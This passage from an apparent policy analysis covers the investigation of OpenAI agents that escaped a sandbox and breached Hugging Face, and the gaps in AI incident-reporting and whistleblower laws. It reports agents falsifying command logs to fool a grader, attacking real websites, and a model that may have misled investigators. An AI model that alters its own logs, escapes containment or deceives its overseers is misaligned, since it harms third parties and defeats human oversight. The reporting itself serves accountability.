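| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything not already public, apart from the general scope and terms |

The investigators asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. They agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They therefore could not establish what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, praised the report but said it hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

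Some of the limits were less severe than they look. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not query the main model either. The company first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to look at more data. OpenAI selected their first set of about 285 transcripts, but they later received a much larger set and substantially revised their report. They tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. The agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps.

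The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often accepted the agents' view of events too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had also falsified the log so that it showed something other than the command that ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler cases. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. People who expect a court to read their e-mails have a similar motive. Automatic logging therefore does not guarantee an accurate record if the system being logged can alter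 the log.

Wijk and colleagues judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Outsiders have to trust them on this, as they do with METR's reviews of Anthropic. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation. He can demand documents and testimony about what OpenAI's managers knew, which the three researchers could not do.

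### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
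2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

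The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the incident fell outside the law because the law excludes safety evaluations. That explanation is probably too broad, since Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. They considered it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest thing to show.

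Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, and the official spoke more than two weeks before the two detailed reports came out. Those reports showed agents falsifying records, which made it easier to argue that deception had occurred. But the agents were mostly trying to fool a grader, and a lawyer could still dispute whether this counted as subverting the developer's monitoring. Under the law, a company must decide such questions before it reports to the state, even though its report is meant to help the state find out what happened.

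The public would have learned very little from a report of the breach under SB 53. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI would have had until about 4 August, two weeks after it voluntarily disclosed the breach. A report needs to include only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries that do not name the companies.

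New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But it defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, so a similar breach in New York might also go unreported.

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on whether an event reveals something unexpected about a model's abilities or a company's safeguards, even if nobody is hurt. They accept that this could discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to report, and suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine reports anonymously. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. OpenAI now wants a stronger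 law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

The state has to find out about violations as well as incidents. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the accusation. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

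### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee could have told outsiders about the agents' behaviour before Hugging Face noticed it. SB 53 protects some employees who do this. They must work on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

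In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law may not cover contractors, or an engineer who maintains servers and happens to see a message between AI agents. California's general employment law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but much of what worries AI companies' staff is legal. None of these provisions protects an employee simply for giving documents to a journalist, as Haugen did. SB 53 also doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of the penalties, a kind of reward that may explain why employees expose so many frauds in health care.

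The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general employment law is broader than SB 53 in some ways, since it covers contractors and former employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

A company can also discourage people from talking after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Vox then obtained leaked company documents containing these terms. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from most of these promises.

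### What incident databases miss

The AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections of reported AI failures, relies heavily on news stories that volunteers submit and editors check. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The rise could mean that AI systems failed more often, that more people used them, or that journalists paid more attention.

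Such a database can mislead readers about how common each kind of failure is. To use invented numbers, suppose that in one year chatbots give 100 shocking answers and AI systems wrongly refuse care to 1,000 patients. If half of the shocking answers but only 1% of the refusals make the news, the database will contain 50 shocking answers and 10 refusals. Refusals would be 91% of the failures but only 17% of the entries.

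Company policies on disclosure also affect the counts. When OpenAI announced its part in the breach, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Other companies' models may also have escaped, and Meta soon disclosed an incident of its own. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed takeover of a German website in May. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* also mentions a breach of Australian government websites by the company's agents. Ranking developers by known incidents would penalize companies for being open and for attracting reporters' attention.

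As with Andersen's former clients, new scrutiny after July brought older incidents to light. Dyck's method would need a comparison group of similar developers that did not come under scrutiny, and there are too few developers to form one. But several incidents surfaced within weeks once people started looking, which suggests that the earlier public record was missing a good deal.

### How long the public waited

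The delays below run from the conduct, or the earliest known evidence of it, to the first public report. For Adam Raine's conversations, the delay runs from his death to the lawsuit.

| Case | First observer | Decisive evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Brown & Williamson knew about addiction | A paralegal | Copied company papers | 31 years |
| Volkswagen's emissions | University researchers | Exhaust measurements on the road | About 7 years |
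| Instagram's effect on teenage girls | The company's researchers | Slides an employee copied | About 2 years |
| Bias in health-care software | University researchers | Scores compared with medical records | At least 4 years |
| Arrest of Robert Williams | The man arrested | Two photographs | 5 months |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users | The model's replies | Days |
| Adam Raine's conversations | His parents | Transcripts on his phone | About 4 months |
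| Hugging Face breach | The victim | Security logs, then matching credentials | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The developer | Alignment tests | Unknown |

Chatbot and agent failures came out much faster than the corporate cases, partly because millions of people use the same model and can post its replies. But the comparison favours AI because ChatGPT has existed for only four years. A failure from 2023 that takes 31 years to come out cannot be in the table yet. The health-care software, which institutions used out of public view, took about as long to expose as some corporate misconduct.

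### Whether weights or activations ever came first

None of the cases in the table began with somebody inspecting a model's weights or activations. Outsiders have found some faults this way, though.

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined weights that Google had published, which represented each word as a list of numbers. Simple arithmetic on these lists completed the phrase "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins examined the weights that represented tokens in open models and noticed a cluster of strange tokens, including Reddit usernames. When they asked OpenAI's closed models to repeat these names, the responses included evasions, different words and insults. OpenAI's models divided text into the same tokens, so open weights had led outsiders to a fault in models they could not inspect.

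Both discoveries concerned tendencies or oddities rather than incidents that had harmed someone. Anthropic's readings of evaluation awareness are a more recent example, but Anthropic made that discovery itself, and outsiders learned of it only because the company chose to publish it.

There seems to be no public case in which outsiders first learned of a harmful incident from a model's weights or activations. This is weak evidence against the tools for studying them, because outsiders have seldom had the chance to use those tools on the models involved. Companies usually discard activations, and harm tends to show up first in what a system does. In the Volkswagen case, too, researchers measured the cars' exhaust four years before others published the code that explained the results.

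The investigators of the Hugging Face breach worked from transcripts and messages, so their account of the agents' motives rests mainly on what the agents wrote. OpenAI has moved the main model's weights to restricted storage, but if the company allowed it, someone could still use them to test whether the agents' written reasons match their activations.
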